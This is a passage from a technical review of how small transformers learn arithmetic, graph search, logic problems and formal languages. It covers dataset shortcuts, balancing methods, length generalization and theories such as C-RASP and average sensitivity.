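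Other work agrees only in part. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also found that a model adding two four-digit numbers learned the leading digit first, even when the answer was written in reverse. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) uses the loss for each digit in five-digit addition to conclude that the model learns the digits independently. Loss curves alone cannot establish this, because learning one digit may help the model learn another without the curves showing it.

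*Shattered Compositionality* trained a model to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, as in 345901 × 8 = 2767208. The model learned the units digit early, while its accuracy also spread from the leading digit to the lower ones. The units digit is probably easier here because a single input digit can narrow down its value. For example, any multiple of 8 ends in an even digit.

A model could learn the digits from the top down and still end up with a reliable procedure for carrying, so the researchers tested trained models on three kinds of unusual sum. Models that added two numbers got 99.99% right when every column produced a carry, 99.98% when the numbers differed only in their last digit, and 98.0% when the answer was within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. Many sums of the last kind, such as 891+109, send a carry through two columns that add up to 9, so the next-door carry heuristic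 could hardly have scored so well. Models that added four numbers scored somewhat lower, at 95.2%, 97.1% and 95.3%. But the researchers had required only 97% accuracy on ordinary sums, so some of these errors may be unrelated to the unusual cases.

Sorting gave clearer evidence that partly learned skills can interfere with each other. The model sometimes output numbers that combined digits from two inputs. It did this in 6.6% of cases when two comparisons between digits disagreed, and in 3.6% when they agreed.

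### How much of the rule the labels supply

Cho and colleagues describe position coupling as a way to build the known structure of a task into a transformer. For addition, that structure is a large part of the rule. Once the labels identify the columns, the model has to learn the 200 cases of column addition, which label to look for next and when to stop. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* measures fairly directly how much the alignment contributes. With digit tokens alone, its transformer got 92.5% of 12-digit problems right and none of the longer ones. When each column was accessible, accuracy at 20 digits was 92.5% with the paper's special number vectors and 89.0% with plain digit codes, so nearly all of the improvement came from the alignment.

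Labels also help mainly with the kind of length they encode. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers, each with up to ten digits. Abacus embeddings label a digit's place within its number, but not the number's place in the list. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, accuracy was 68.6% with Abacus embeddings and 55.3% with FIRE. When the list grew to 30 numbers, accuracy was 9.7% with Abacus embeddings and 21.4% with FIRE.

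One could reply that people get the same help when they write numbers in columns, and nobody concludes that they cannot add. The labels also leave the model with something to learn. Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled labels and vectors of d numbers can add numbers with up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, which is over a million for d = 57. So the full procedure is expressible, but training does not always find it. One-layer models trained on up to 10 digits had a median accuracy above 95% only up to 70 digits, even though they had practiced on labels for 200. (Without any positional information, no one-layer transformer can learn to add, because 12+34 and 21+43 contain the same tokens and would get the same first answer digit.)

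The labelled models seem to have learned a rule for adding numbers whose columns are already marked. This is more than a heuristic for short sums, but it isn't evidence that they could find the columns on their own. The unlabelled models that reached much longer sums came closer to finding the columns themselves, but *Extrapolation by Association* and the self-improvement experiment both included long inputs in training. Neither shows whether a transformer trained only on short, unlabelled sums can reliably learn to add much longer ones.

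## Removing shortcuts from graph and logic data

A model is unlikely to guess the answer to a long sum, but many graph and logic problems have yes-or-no answers, so guessing is right about half the time. A model can do better than that by using any visible property that occurs more often with "yes" than with "no". Randomly generated problems almost always have such properties. For example, random graphs with more links have more connected points, and larger random sets of rules prove more statements. A model that only counts links or rules can therefore do well on test problems from the same generator.

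### A small graph whose links give away the answer

Suppose a program draws six points and includes each of the 15 possible links with probability 1/4. The model has to say whether a path joins two of the points, A and B. The answer is yes for 49.7% of these graphs, so the dataset looks balanced. But the number of links at a point, called its degree, reveals a great deal:

| Links at A | Links at B | Chance that a path joins them |
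|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 59% |
| 1 | 2 | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% |

A heuristic that answers yes whenever A and B each have at least one link is right 89.7% of the time, without following any paths. It fails if the graph consists of two separate triangles, with A in one and B in the other, because each point then has two links but no path joins them. The program draws two separate triangles only about once in 5,500 graphs, so a random test of 1,000 graphs would probably contain none.

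The obvious remedy is to keep equally many connected and unconnected pairs for each combination of degrees. This is expensive. If a share p of a group has the more common answer, then filling a group of the same size with equal numbers of both answers means drawing k times as many examples, where

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

When A and B have two links each, p is 0.977 and k is about 22. When one of them has no links, p is 1 and no amount of sampling helps, so the experimenter has to leave these cases out.

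### Two samplers for the same logic problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found leaks of this kind in SimpleLogic, their set of logic problems. Each problem lists some facts about Alice and some rules, and asks whether a further statement about her follows. For example, the fact might be that Alice is kind, and the rules "if kind, then calm" and "if calm and brave, then proud". It follows that she is calm, but not that she is proud. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, each rule has one to three conditions, and a solution takes up to six steps.

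BERT, the fill-in-the-blank transformer, can represent a solution to the task. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first applies all the rules once, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. They wanted to know whether training would find such a solution.

Sampling SimpleLogic problems uniformly would not work, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The problems came from two samplers instead. Rule-Priority first picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then draws the facts and rules at random and computes the answer. Label-Priority first sets which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws rules consistent with that. Both can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so a model that had learned to reason should do well on both. The table shows the accuracy of trained models by the number of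 steps required.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Label-Priority with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

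Training on both samplers did not solve the problem, since a slight change to one of them brought accuracy on six-step problems back to near chance. Zhang and colleagues apparently started from BERT's pretrained weights, but pretraining does not seem to be the cause. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority problems. Their basic model scored 87.9% on new problems from the same sampler and 56.8% on Label-Priority ones.

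### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

The number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem leaks information about the answer, because adding a rule can make a new statement provable but can never make a provable statement unprovable. Problems with more rules therefore tend to have more provable statements, whichever sampler produced them. With Rule-Priority, the answer is yes for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. The exact relationship between the number of rules and the answer differs between samplers, so a model that relies on it will make mistakes when the sampler changes.

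To test whether their model relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a training set with equal numbers of yes and no answers for each rule count up to 80. They kept the dataset's size and distribution of rule counts the same, so they had to generate ten times as many problems and discard most of them. Accuracy on six-step Label-Priority problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

The original model also scored lower on balanced six-step problems (88.3%) than on ordinary Rule-Priority ones (95.5%). Zhang and colleagues argue that only a reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. This claim is slightly too strong, because the model trained on balanced data also scored lower on the balanced problems (94.4%) than on the ordinary ones (97.0%). The balanced problems are probably a little harder, which would explain part of the drop.

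Other statistics also help predict the answer. A yes is more likely when a problem has more facts and less likely when it has more conditions per rule. Removing several of these shortcuts at once quickly becomes impractical. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes, so balancing them takes about 5.5 times as many examples. If the average length of the rules must also fall in a narrow range, the share of yes answers rises to 97.5%, and balancing takes 20 times as many examples. Also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises the share to 99.1% and the number of examples needed to 55.6 times as many. There are many other such statistics, and some may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

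Even with unlimited computing power, removing every pattern from the data would leave no task to learn. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the pairs and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean labelling "not bad" positive in one example and negative in another, which would leave nothing to learn. The rule is itself a pattern in the data, so the experimenter has to decide in advance which patterns count as shortcuts.

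### Matched pairs with opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet paired each problem with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer, instead of discarding examples. To make an unprovable statement provable, they added one rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion. To make a provable statement unprovable, they removed rules or facts one at a time until no proof was left, usually replacing each with a similar one that didn't help prove the statement. In Rule-Priority data, the pairing reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. The number of rules that conclude the queried statement was still correlated with the answer at 0.131, down from 0.486.

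Vompa and Tammet also found a shortcut that earlier balancing had missed. A provable statement takes the same number of steps whether one works forwards from the facts or backwards from the statement. For an unprovable statement, the two searches can stop at different depths. Earlier work had balanced unprovable problems by backward depth, which left most of them with very shallow forward searches, so a model could use forward depth as a clue to the answer. Vompa and Tammet balanced by forward depth instead.

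Adding the twins alone reduced accuracy. The basic model fell from 87.9% to 55.7% on Rule-Priority problems, which suggests that it had relied on the shortcuts and could not learn from anything else without them. The twins helped once every token in the problem could attend to every other and the model was also trained to write out proofs. With both changes, a model that answered directly scored 81.0% on Label-Priority problems without the twins and 85.7% with them. With equal numbers of training examples, the gain averaged about 8 points over three seeds but varied a lot between them. When the model wrote out its proof before answering, accuracy reached 97.4%.

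So the failure across samplers could be overcome, but the twins account for only part of the improvement. They also introduce a new correlation, because twins with more rules are more likely to have the answer "no". Vompa and Tammet point out that a model that could tell twins from originals could exploit the correlation in each group.

### Graph search and lookahead

A random generator can also fail by producing almost no hard cases. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers from scratch on graphs with one-way links and no loops. Given a start and a goal, the model has to output the next point on a path between them. The difficulty depends on how far it must search before it can rule out the wrong turns, which they call the lookahead:

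L = min( length of the path to the goal, length of the longest other path from the start )

The other paths must share only the starting point with the correct one. If the goal is five links away and the only wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is 2, because the model can pick the right branch by detecting that the other one stops.

They compared three generators:

- The naive one adds links at random. Most of its graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a lookahead above 6 is astronomically unlikely.
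- The star generator places the start at the centre of several chains of equal length, with the goal at the end of one of them.
- The balanced one makes each lookahead equally common. It builds a chain of L links from the start to the goal and adds wrong branches that are at least as long.

At this stage, a balanced graph still contains a shortcut, because the start is the only point with no incoming link and every other point has exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start, along with extra points whose random links give a few points many connections. Finally, it shuffles all the labels.

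Each model had six layers and trained on 883 million examples of up to 41 points. The model trained on naive graphs did badly on larger lookaheads, including some it had occasionally seen in training, such as 5. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. The model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20 was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph.

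Another model, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12, also solved those with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none beyond that. Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights and traced which ones mattered for the answer. In most of the graphs they examined, the models seemed to keep a set of reachable points for each point and merge these sets from layer to layer. For example, if point 1 reaches point 3 and point 3 reaches point 5, merging their sets adds point 5 to the points that point 1 can reach. Merging the largest available sets could double the reach in every layer, but the models often merged smaller ones. The smaller merges were enough for lookaheads up to 12, so the model learned a general method but carried it out only about as far as the training data required.

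With the model size fixed, the share of runs that learned the training data fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger models did not clearly need less training. Models still had difficulty with larger graphs when allowed to write out their search one step at a time. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, but they tested only small models and acknowledge that much larger ones or a different training schedule might succeed.

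The difficulty probably lies in learning graph search, not in what transformers can express. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for depth-first search, in which the model writes out each step, follows one branch to its end and then backs up. With k ≥ 3 layers, such a model can also look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers. They also proved that an idealized form of training finds the two-layer solution if the training data are suitably chosen. Yet when Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer models on a similar task, the models still struggled as graphs grew.

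### Graphs too large for the model to solve

Adding more hard cases to the training data can hurt a model that is unable to solve them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points. Given all the links in a graph, the model had to predict whether a path joins each pair of points. It got nearly every new random graph completely right. But it got almost none completely right when the graphs were two separate chains of ten points, or two separate groups of ten in which every point links to every other.

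They worked out how far such a model can follow a path. A square table A represents the graph, with a 1 for each pair of linked points and each point paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. In Aᵏ, the product of k copies of A, the entry for two points is above zero exactly when a path of at most k links joins them. Each attention layer can multiply three copies of its input, so the first layer can turn A into A³ and the second can turn A³ into A⁹.

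After L layers, the model can therefore follow paths of up to 3^L links. Ye and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer that appends each layer's output to its input instead of adding the two. It can solve every graph whose diameter, the most links in any shortest path between two connected points, is at most 3^L. They also proved that, if no weight is negative, every setting of the weights fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. Trained models matched this limit even when weights could be negative, and so did an ordinary two-layer transformer. Two-layer models were reliable up to nine links and unreliable beyond that.

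A chain of ten points has a diameter of exactly 9, so the two-layer models could have solved the two chains. Ye and colleagues traced the failure to training graphs with larger diameters. They showed that, under certain symmetry assumptions, the simplified model's weights split into two parts. One follows links, and the other responds to the degrees of the two points, wherever those points are in the graph.

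Suppose a connected training graph has a diameter of 12, which is beyond the model's capacity. The part of the model that follows links can't detect that two points 12 links apart are connected, so only the degree part can lower the loss on that pair. Training strengthens the degree part, which can't wrongly predict a connection in this graph because every pair is connected. In graphs with several pieces, the degree part predicts connections that don't exist, so training weakens it. The model keeps the degree part if connected graphs beyond its capacity make up a large enough share of the data.

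If this is right, removing those graphs should remove the heuristic. Training a one-layer model only on graphs with a diameter of up to 3 almost eliminated the degree part. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on graphs with a diameter of up to 9 learned to solve the two chains and did better on the two densely linked groups. Removing the graphs with the longest paths therefore made the models better at long chains. A small share of oversized graphs did no harm. But also removing the graphs at the limit of a one-layer model's capacity made it fail on longer chains that it could have solved.

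### Building and testing a dataset

The experimenter first has to choose a measure of difficulty, because random sampling rarely produces a useful range. Lookahead and graph diameter are better measures than size, since a large graph can be easy. For problems whose answer is no, the measure should reflect how far a model has to search to rule out a path or proof. The experimenter can then sample each level of difficulty equally often, up to the limit of what the model can express. Ye and colleagues' formula gives this limit for connectivity, but most tasks have no such formula, so the practical alternative is to try several cut-offs.

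Training data should still include easy examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studied transformers that receive feedback only on their final answer to a question about a chain of points. It proved that they learn to move along the chain step by step if a fixed share of the training examples is easy enough.

Choosing hard problems can also help remove shortcuts. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether a set of statements can all be true together. The answer is nearly always yes when there are few statements and nearly always no when there are many. They sampled most problems from the narrow range in between, where about half have each answer, so counting the statements is little help in guessing the answer. These problems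 are also the hardest. On hard problems, a model trained this way scored 86.4%, compared with 78.7% for one trained on a wide random range. It also did better on easy problems.

The next step is to match simple statistics between the examples with each answer. A quick check is to fit a basic statistical model to counts alone, such as links, rules and degrees. If the model predicts the answer better than guessing, the data still contain a shortcut. Pairing examples with twins that have the opposite answer wastes fewer examples than discarding those that upset the balance. The experimenter should then repeat the check and also test whether a model can tell the twins from the originals. Passing the check shows only that the basic model can't predict the answer from the listed statistics.

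For this reason, the most informative test uses a second generator that covers the same problems but makes its choices in a different order. It will usually have different leaks, so a model that relies on those of the first should do worse. The second generator's data has to be kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues trained on both of their samplers, so they needed a third to expose the failure. It also helps to add hand-built cases that defeat a particular heuristic, such as the two triangles.

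A model may score low on the second generator simply because its problems are harder. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) trained transformers on grids and on graphs made of separate chains. Those trained on grids became almost perfect on grids, but those trained on chains did not generalize even to other graphs of that kind. The experimenter should therefore also train a model on the second generator, as Zhang and colleagues did, to confirm that the model can learn its problems.

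### Does a balanced dataset test the right thing?

One objection to balancing the training data is that the data a deployed model receives will never be balanced. More can be proved from larger sets of rules, so a model that uses this fact when it is unsure will be right more often than one that ignores it. Schwartz and Stanovsky make a similar argument about language. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and listeners fill the gaps with what is usually true, such as that someone who has just received a gift is happy. Balancing such associations out of the training data would remove useful knowledge. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept, however, that balancing can help against some misleading correlations.

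The argument is convincing for ordinary language but weaker for SimpleLogic, where the problem states everything the model needs. A default guess can help there only if the model has failed to work out the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, balancing the number of rules did not reduce accuracy on the original, unbalanced distribution, where accuracy on six-step problems rose slightly. But balancing the training data can seriously impair learning, as Vompa and Tammet's basic model hardly learned anything once its training data included the twins.

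That is a reason to be careful with balanced training data, but not to avoid balanced tests. In the six-point graphs, the heuristic that checks whether A and B each have a link scores 89.7% on random cases. On pairs matched for degree, it scores 50% because it outputs yes every time. Although 89.7% is an accurate estimate of how often the heuristic will be right on graphs from that generator, the matched pairs show that it does not detect whether there is a path.

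## Generating tests from formal languages

A random string usually breaks a formal language's rule in some obvious way, so a model may be able to reject it without learning the rule. Experimenters have to guard against such shortcuts, as they do with graphs and logic problems. Unlike most other tasks, formal languages also have a theory that predicts which rules a transformer will learn well enough to apply to longer strings. When a model fails, the experimenter can check whether the theory predicted the failure.

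Three formal languages, each a set of strings with an exact rule, appear in much of this work:

- Parity contains the strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s, such as 1011 but not 1001.
- Majority contains the strings with more 1s than 0s.
- Balanced brackets are the correctly paired strings. Reading from left to right, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones never falls below zero, and it ends at zero.

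### Sampling members and non-members

Training a model to recognize a formal language requires strings that belong to the language and strings that don't. When generating strings that belong, it helps to choose the length first, because the number of binary strings doubles with each extra symbol. A program that drew evenly from all parity strings of up to 40 symbols would pick one with exactly 40 about half the time. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) make each possible length equally likely and then draw a string of that length.

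Non-members are harder to choose well. The easy method is to draw random strings and discard any members. For balanced brackets, a model can reject most of the remaining strings by checking only whether they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bracket strings of length 20, and C(20,10) = 184,756 of them have ten opening and ten closing brackets. If one of these is unbalanced, flipping every bracket after its first unmatched closing bracket gives a string with 9 opening and 11 closing brackets. Every string with 9 opening and 11 closing brackets comes from exactly one unbalanced string, so there are C(20,9) = 167,960 unbalanced strings. That leaves 184,756 − 167,960 = 16,796 balanced strings, which is the tenth Catalan number, C(20,10)/11.

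Of the 1,031,780 non-members, 863,820 have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting check rejects 83.7% of random non-members. It accepts every member, so it scores 91.9% on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. At length 100, it rejects about 92% of random non-members, so a model that only counts would seem to improve on longer strings.

The remedy is to use near misses, which are non-members that resemble members. Shuffling the brackets of a member keeps the counts equal and gives a non-member ten times out of eleven. This defeats the counting check, but another simple check, whether the string starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one, still works quite well:

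| Check | Random non-members rejected | Shuffled non-members rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 83.7% | 0% |
| Correct first and last bracket | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| Both | 96.9% | 81.1% |
| The full rule | 100% | 100% |

Shuffling the other 18 brackets while keeping the first and last in place produces a non-member about 65% of the time, and these non-members pass both checks.

Butoi and colleagues use a method that works for many languages. Half of their proposed non-members are random strings. The other half are members with random edits, usually one or two, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol. The program then checks whether each proposed string is a member, because an edited string may still be one. With one type of bracket, a single edit always makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets unequal, so these near misses would often fail to catch a model that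 only compares these numbers. The experimenter still has to check which heuristics would misclassify the near misses.

Butoi and colleagues examined one transformer trained to recognize strings that repeat 01 and another trained to recognize strings of two bracket types nested at most three deep. Both had the most trouble with near misses, invalid strings one or two edits away from a valid one, even though their training data contained many of them.

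### Average sensitivity

One theory of what transformers can learn starts from a rule's average sensitivity, which measures how easily the right answer changes when the input does. For a string of n binary symbols, sensitivity is the number of symbols that would change the answer if flipped on their own. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings.

For parity, it is n, because flipping any symbol changes the answer. For the rule "the first symbol is 1", it is 1. In majority, with n odd, a symbol matters only when the others are tied, so the average sensitivity is

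n × C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

This is about 3.7 for 21 symbols and 17.9 for 501, growing in proportion to √n.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect average sensitivity to training. They take a transformer that already computes a rule and study how much its outputs change when its weights change by a tiny random amount. With the two answers coded as 1 and −1, they prove that on very long strings the average squared change in output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the string length n, provided the model is wide enough for its depth. This bound stays near 1 for parity, however small the change to the weights, but falls towards zero for majority as the strings get longer.

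Slightly changing the weights of a transformer that solves parity can therefore make it get long strings wrong, which makes such a solution very hard to find by training. Transformers can still express parity. Hahn and Rofin cite a hand-built one that computes it with the help of layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector. In their experiments, solutions for parity became more fragile as the training strings got longer, while those for majority did not change significantly. The theoretical effect disappears when the model can write out intermediate results, probably because each step then depends only on the running parity and the next symbol.

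Average sensitivity is a poor measure of how difficult balanced brackets are. Flipping any bracket in a balanced string unbalances it, but balanced strings are so rare that the average sensitivity at length 20 is only about 0.64. By this measure, recognizing balanced brackets would be easier than reading the first symbol. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that the theory covers only yes-or-no rules on uniformly random strings, and almost all random bracket strings are unbalanced and easy to reject.

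### Counting programs

A second theory classifies languages by whether a short counting program can recognize them. C-RASP is a small programming language for writing such programs. At each position in a string, a program can check the current symbol, count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare sums of these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Later lines can use the results of earlier ones, but there are no loops.

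*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* gives a program for one type of bracket nested at most four deep, which amounts to three lines:

1. The number of opening brackets so far, minus the number of closing ones, is between 0 and 4.
2. Line 1 has been true at every position so far.
3. The numbers of opening and closing brackets so far are equal.

The string is balanced if lines 2 and 3 are true at the last position. Removing the upper limit of 4 allows any depth.

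No such program can recognize parity, even on strings made only of 1s. In these strings, a condition on the current symbol is true at every position or at none. Its count therefore either grows by one at each position or stays the same, so any comparison between sums of such counts eventually settles on true or false. Every later line that uses the result eventually settles too. The correct answer for parity alternates with each added 1, so every program gives the wrong answer on some of these strings.

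*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) reports that C-RASP also cannot recognize balanced strings with two types of bracket. For example, `([)]` is invalid because the brackets cross, yet each type passes the counting test on its own.

Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that, under an idealized learning procedure, transformers are guaranteed to generalize to all lengths for exactly the languages that C-RASP programs can define. The theorem does not give the required length of the training strings, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, which summarizes the theorem, proves that no algorithm can calculate this length in general, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

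The proof turns any equation in whole numbers into a counting program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, from a program's size, a string length by which any two programs of that size that behave differently must disagree. Comparing the equation's program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to that length, would then show whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation, so no algorithm can calculate such a length in general. For a restricted class of programs, equivalent to transformers with a fixed number of digits of precision, a sufficient length does exist, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program. So perfect accuracy up to some length can't show that a model has learned the rule unless something else limits how complicated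 its procedure could be.

### Experiments on longer strings

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2023), an influential early study, compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognize them. According to Butoi and colleagues, the networks in that experiment had to turn one string into another, whereas the hierarchy is about accepting or rejecting strings.

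Butoi and colleagues therefore trained networks to accept or reject strings. Each network had about 64,000 weights and was trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested on strings of up to 500. The mean below covers ten runs. The best result comes from 40 runs in which strings of up to 80 symbols helped decide when to stop training.

| Language | Transformer, mean | Transformer, best | Recurrent network (LSTM), best |
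|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56% | 60% | 100% |
| Majority | 97% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Two bracket types, at most three deep | 70% | 82% | 98% |
| Even Pairs | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The recurrent network is a useful control. It learned parity from the same kind of data, so a lack of information in the data can't explain the transformer's failure.

Results on Even Pairs, the language of strings in which neighboring symbols differ an even number of times, depend heavily on the form of the task. Delétang and colleagues had found that transformers struggled with it and recurrent networks excelled, but in the new experiments transformers did better on average. The rule sounds like parity, but it is equivalent to checking that the first and last symbols are the same, so it has low sensitivity. A model that compares only those two symbols is therefore applying the rule, even though it appears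 to be taking a shortcut.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) tests C-RASP's predictions on 125 regular languages, which are languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Parity, for example, needs only two states, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". The paper gives a method for deciding whether any regular language is in C-RASP, which made it possible to label all 125 as inside or outside it.

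Two very similar languages can differ in whether they belong to C-RASP. The language of all sequences of the blocks ab and bbaa does, but the language of all sequences of ab and aabb does not. In the second language, a string can begin with aabba or abaab. After aabba, a new block has just started, so the next symbol can be a or b. After abaab, the string is three symbols into aabb, so the next symbol must be b. Yet both beginnings have three a's and two b's, and the running difference (a's minus b's) takes the same values equally often (1 three times, 0 and 2 once each), so these counts can't tell them apart. A more elaborate program could distinguish this particular pair, but no single program works for the whole language. In the first language, ab takes the running difference above zero and bbaa takes it below, which makes such counts far more informative.

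The models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and had to predict the machine's state after each symbol. They had no positional encoding, and a filler token after each symbol kept them from reading the state directly off the latest symbol. On strings of up to 500 symbols, accuracy stayed almost perfect for languages in C-RASP and fell quickly for the others. This pattern held with ten times as much training data. It also held for 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

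Yang and colleagues chose each model's size and learning rate by its accuracy on the longest test strings, and the main results show the best run for each language, so the successes may be better than a typical run would achieve. The failures are more convincing because they remained even after a search for the best model. Averages over several successful runs showed the same divide between successes and failures.

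The divide is less clear when models only accept or reject whole strings. Jerad and colleagues report the best accuracy of five ordinary transformers on several languages. Among the languages in C-RASP, it was 85% for brackets of one type and 90% for strings of a's followed by equally many b's. Among those outside C-RASP, it was 83% for brackets of two types and 68% for palindromes. The languages in C-RASP scored higher, which fits the theory, but the two bracket languages differ by only two percentage points. A model gets much less feedback from judging a whole string than from predicting a state at every position, so it may do poorly even on a language that should be learnable because it is in C-RASP.

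### The share of weight settings that solve a task

C-RASP gives a yes-or-no prediction, but some learnable rules generalize much better than others. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) try to measure this difference. They restrict every weight to between −B and B and calculate what share of possible weight settings solves the task on every string of length n. If this share shrinks quickly as n grows, a solution for short strings is less likely to work on long ones.

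They calculated how the share shrinks for small one-layer transformers and trained 20 models on each of three tasks, using inputs of up to 51 symbols. The table shows average accuracy on inputs about ten times as long. In the lookup task, the input specifies a position and the model must return the symbol there.

| Task | Share of settings that solve it, roughly in proportion to | Accuracy on long strings |
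|---|---|---|
| First symbol | a constant | 100% |
| Majority | 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Lookup | 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Lookup, redesigned model | 1/n | 85.1% |
| Parity | 0 for long strings | not trained |

The lookup result comes from how attention works. To read position k, the model must give it a higher attention score than its neighbors. An error in one combination of weights shifts the scores by an amount that grows with k², and an error in another shifts them by an amount that grows with k. For the model to work at every position up to n, the first combination must be accurate to about 1/n² and the second to about 1/n, and the product of these tolerances is about 1/n³.

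Zhu and Chiang then changed the model so that the first error could no longer grow in this way, leaving only the factor of 1/n. Accuracy on long strings rose from about 60% to 85%. This is good evidence that they had found a cause of the failure, since they had used the calculation to decide what to change. Among the original models, those with smaller errors in the two combinations also tended to do better on unseen lengths.

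The measure seems less reliable for comparing different models. When Zhu and Chiang added a positional encoding to the majority model, the share shrank as 1/(n³ log n), slightly faster than for lookup, but accuracy was 87.5%, far above lookup's 59.6%. They note that training does not pick weights uniformly at random, which may explain the exception. The parity result is also limited to models with one layer and no layer normalization. These can't express parity on long strings, whereas some larger transformers can.

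### Changing how often a model meets part of a rule

Formal languages also make it easier to isolate how frequency affects learning. To even out how often countries appeared, Chan and colleagues had to choose different web passages, which also changed the topics. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar problem arises even when a program generates all the data, and offers a way to reduce it.

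Their data come from probabilistic automata, which generate a string by moving from state to state. Each move has a probability and adds a symbol to the string. In one example, a string that starts with "a" contains only "a"s, while a string that starts with "b" follows a version of the parity rule. Making "b" a more likely first symbol adds more parity strings to the training data, but it also changes the typical string length. If a model trained on few parity strings does badly on parity, the cause could be the small number of examples, the change in string length or the difficulty of parity itself.

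The usual approach is to create many automata with different probabilities, train a model on strings from each, and compare how often a state occurred with how well the model learned it. This only gives a correlation, because automata that visit a state often may differ in other ways from those that rarely do. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead keep each automaton unchanged and generate from it a set of strings in which chosen moves occur exactly N times in total.

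A program can generate a set of strings that uses a chosen move a required number of times in total by tracking counts along with probabilities. Suppose a string from some automaton uses the move zero, one or two times with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the experimenter wants two strings with two uses in total. The possible splits are 0+2, 1+1 and 2+0, with probabilities 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10. Dividing by their sum, 0.29, gives chances of about 34%, 31% and 34%. The program picks a split at random with these chances, then writes each string step by step, adjusting the probability of every move so that the string ends with the required number of uses. Generating ordinary sets until one had the right total would take far too long for most totals.

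The models learn from the automaton's true probabilities for the next symbol, so changing which strings appear does not change the correct answers. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also measure the error separately for each state or symbol, because a model can have a low overall error while failing on the state or symbol being studied.

In the parity example, the two methods gave different learning curves. Under the intervention, as the "odd" state became more frequent, the transformer's error on that state levelled off, while the recurrent network's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

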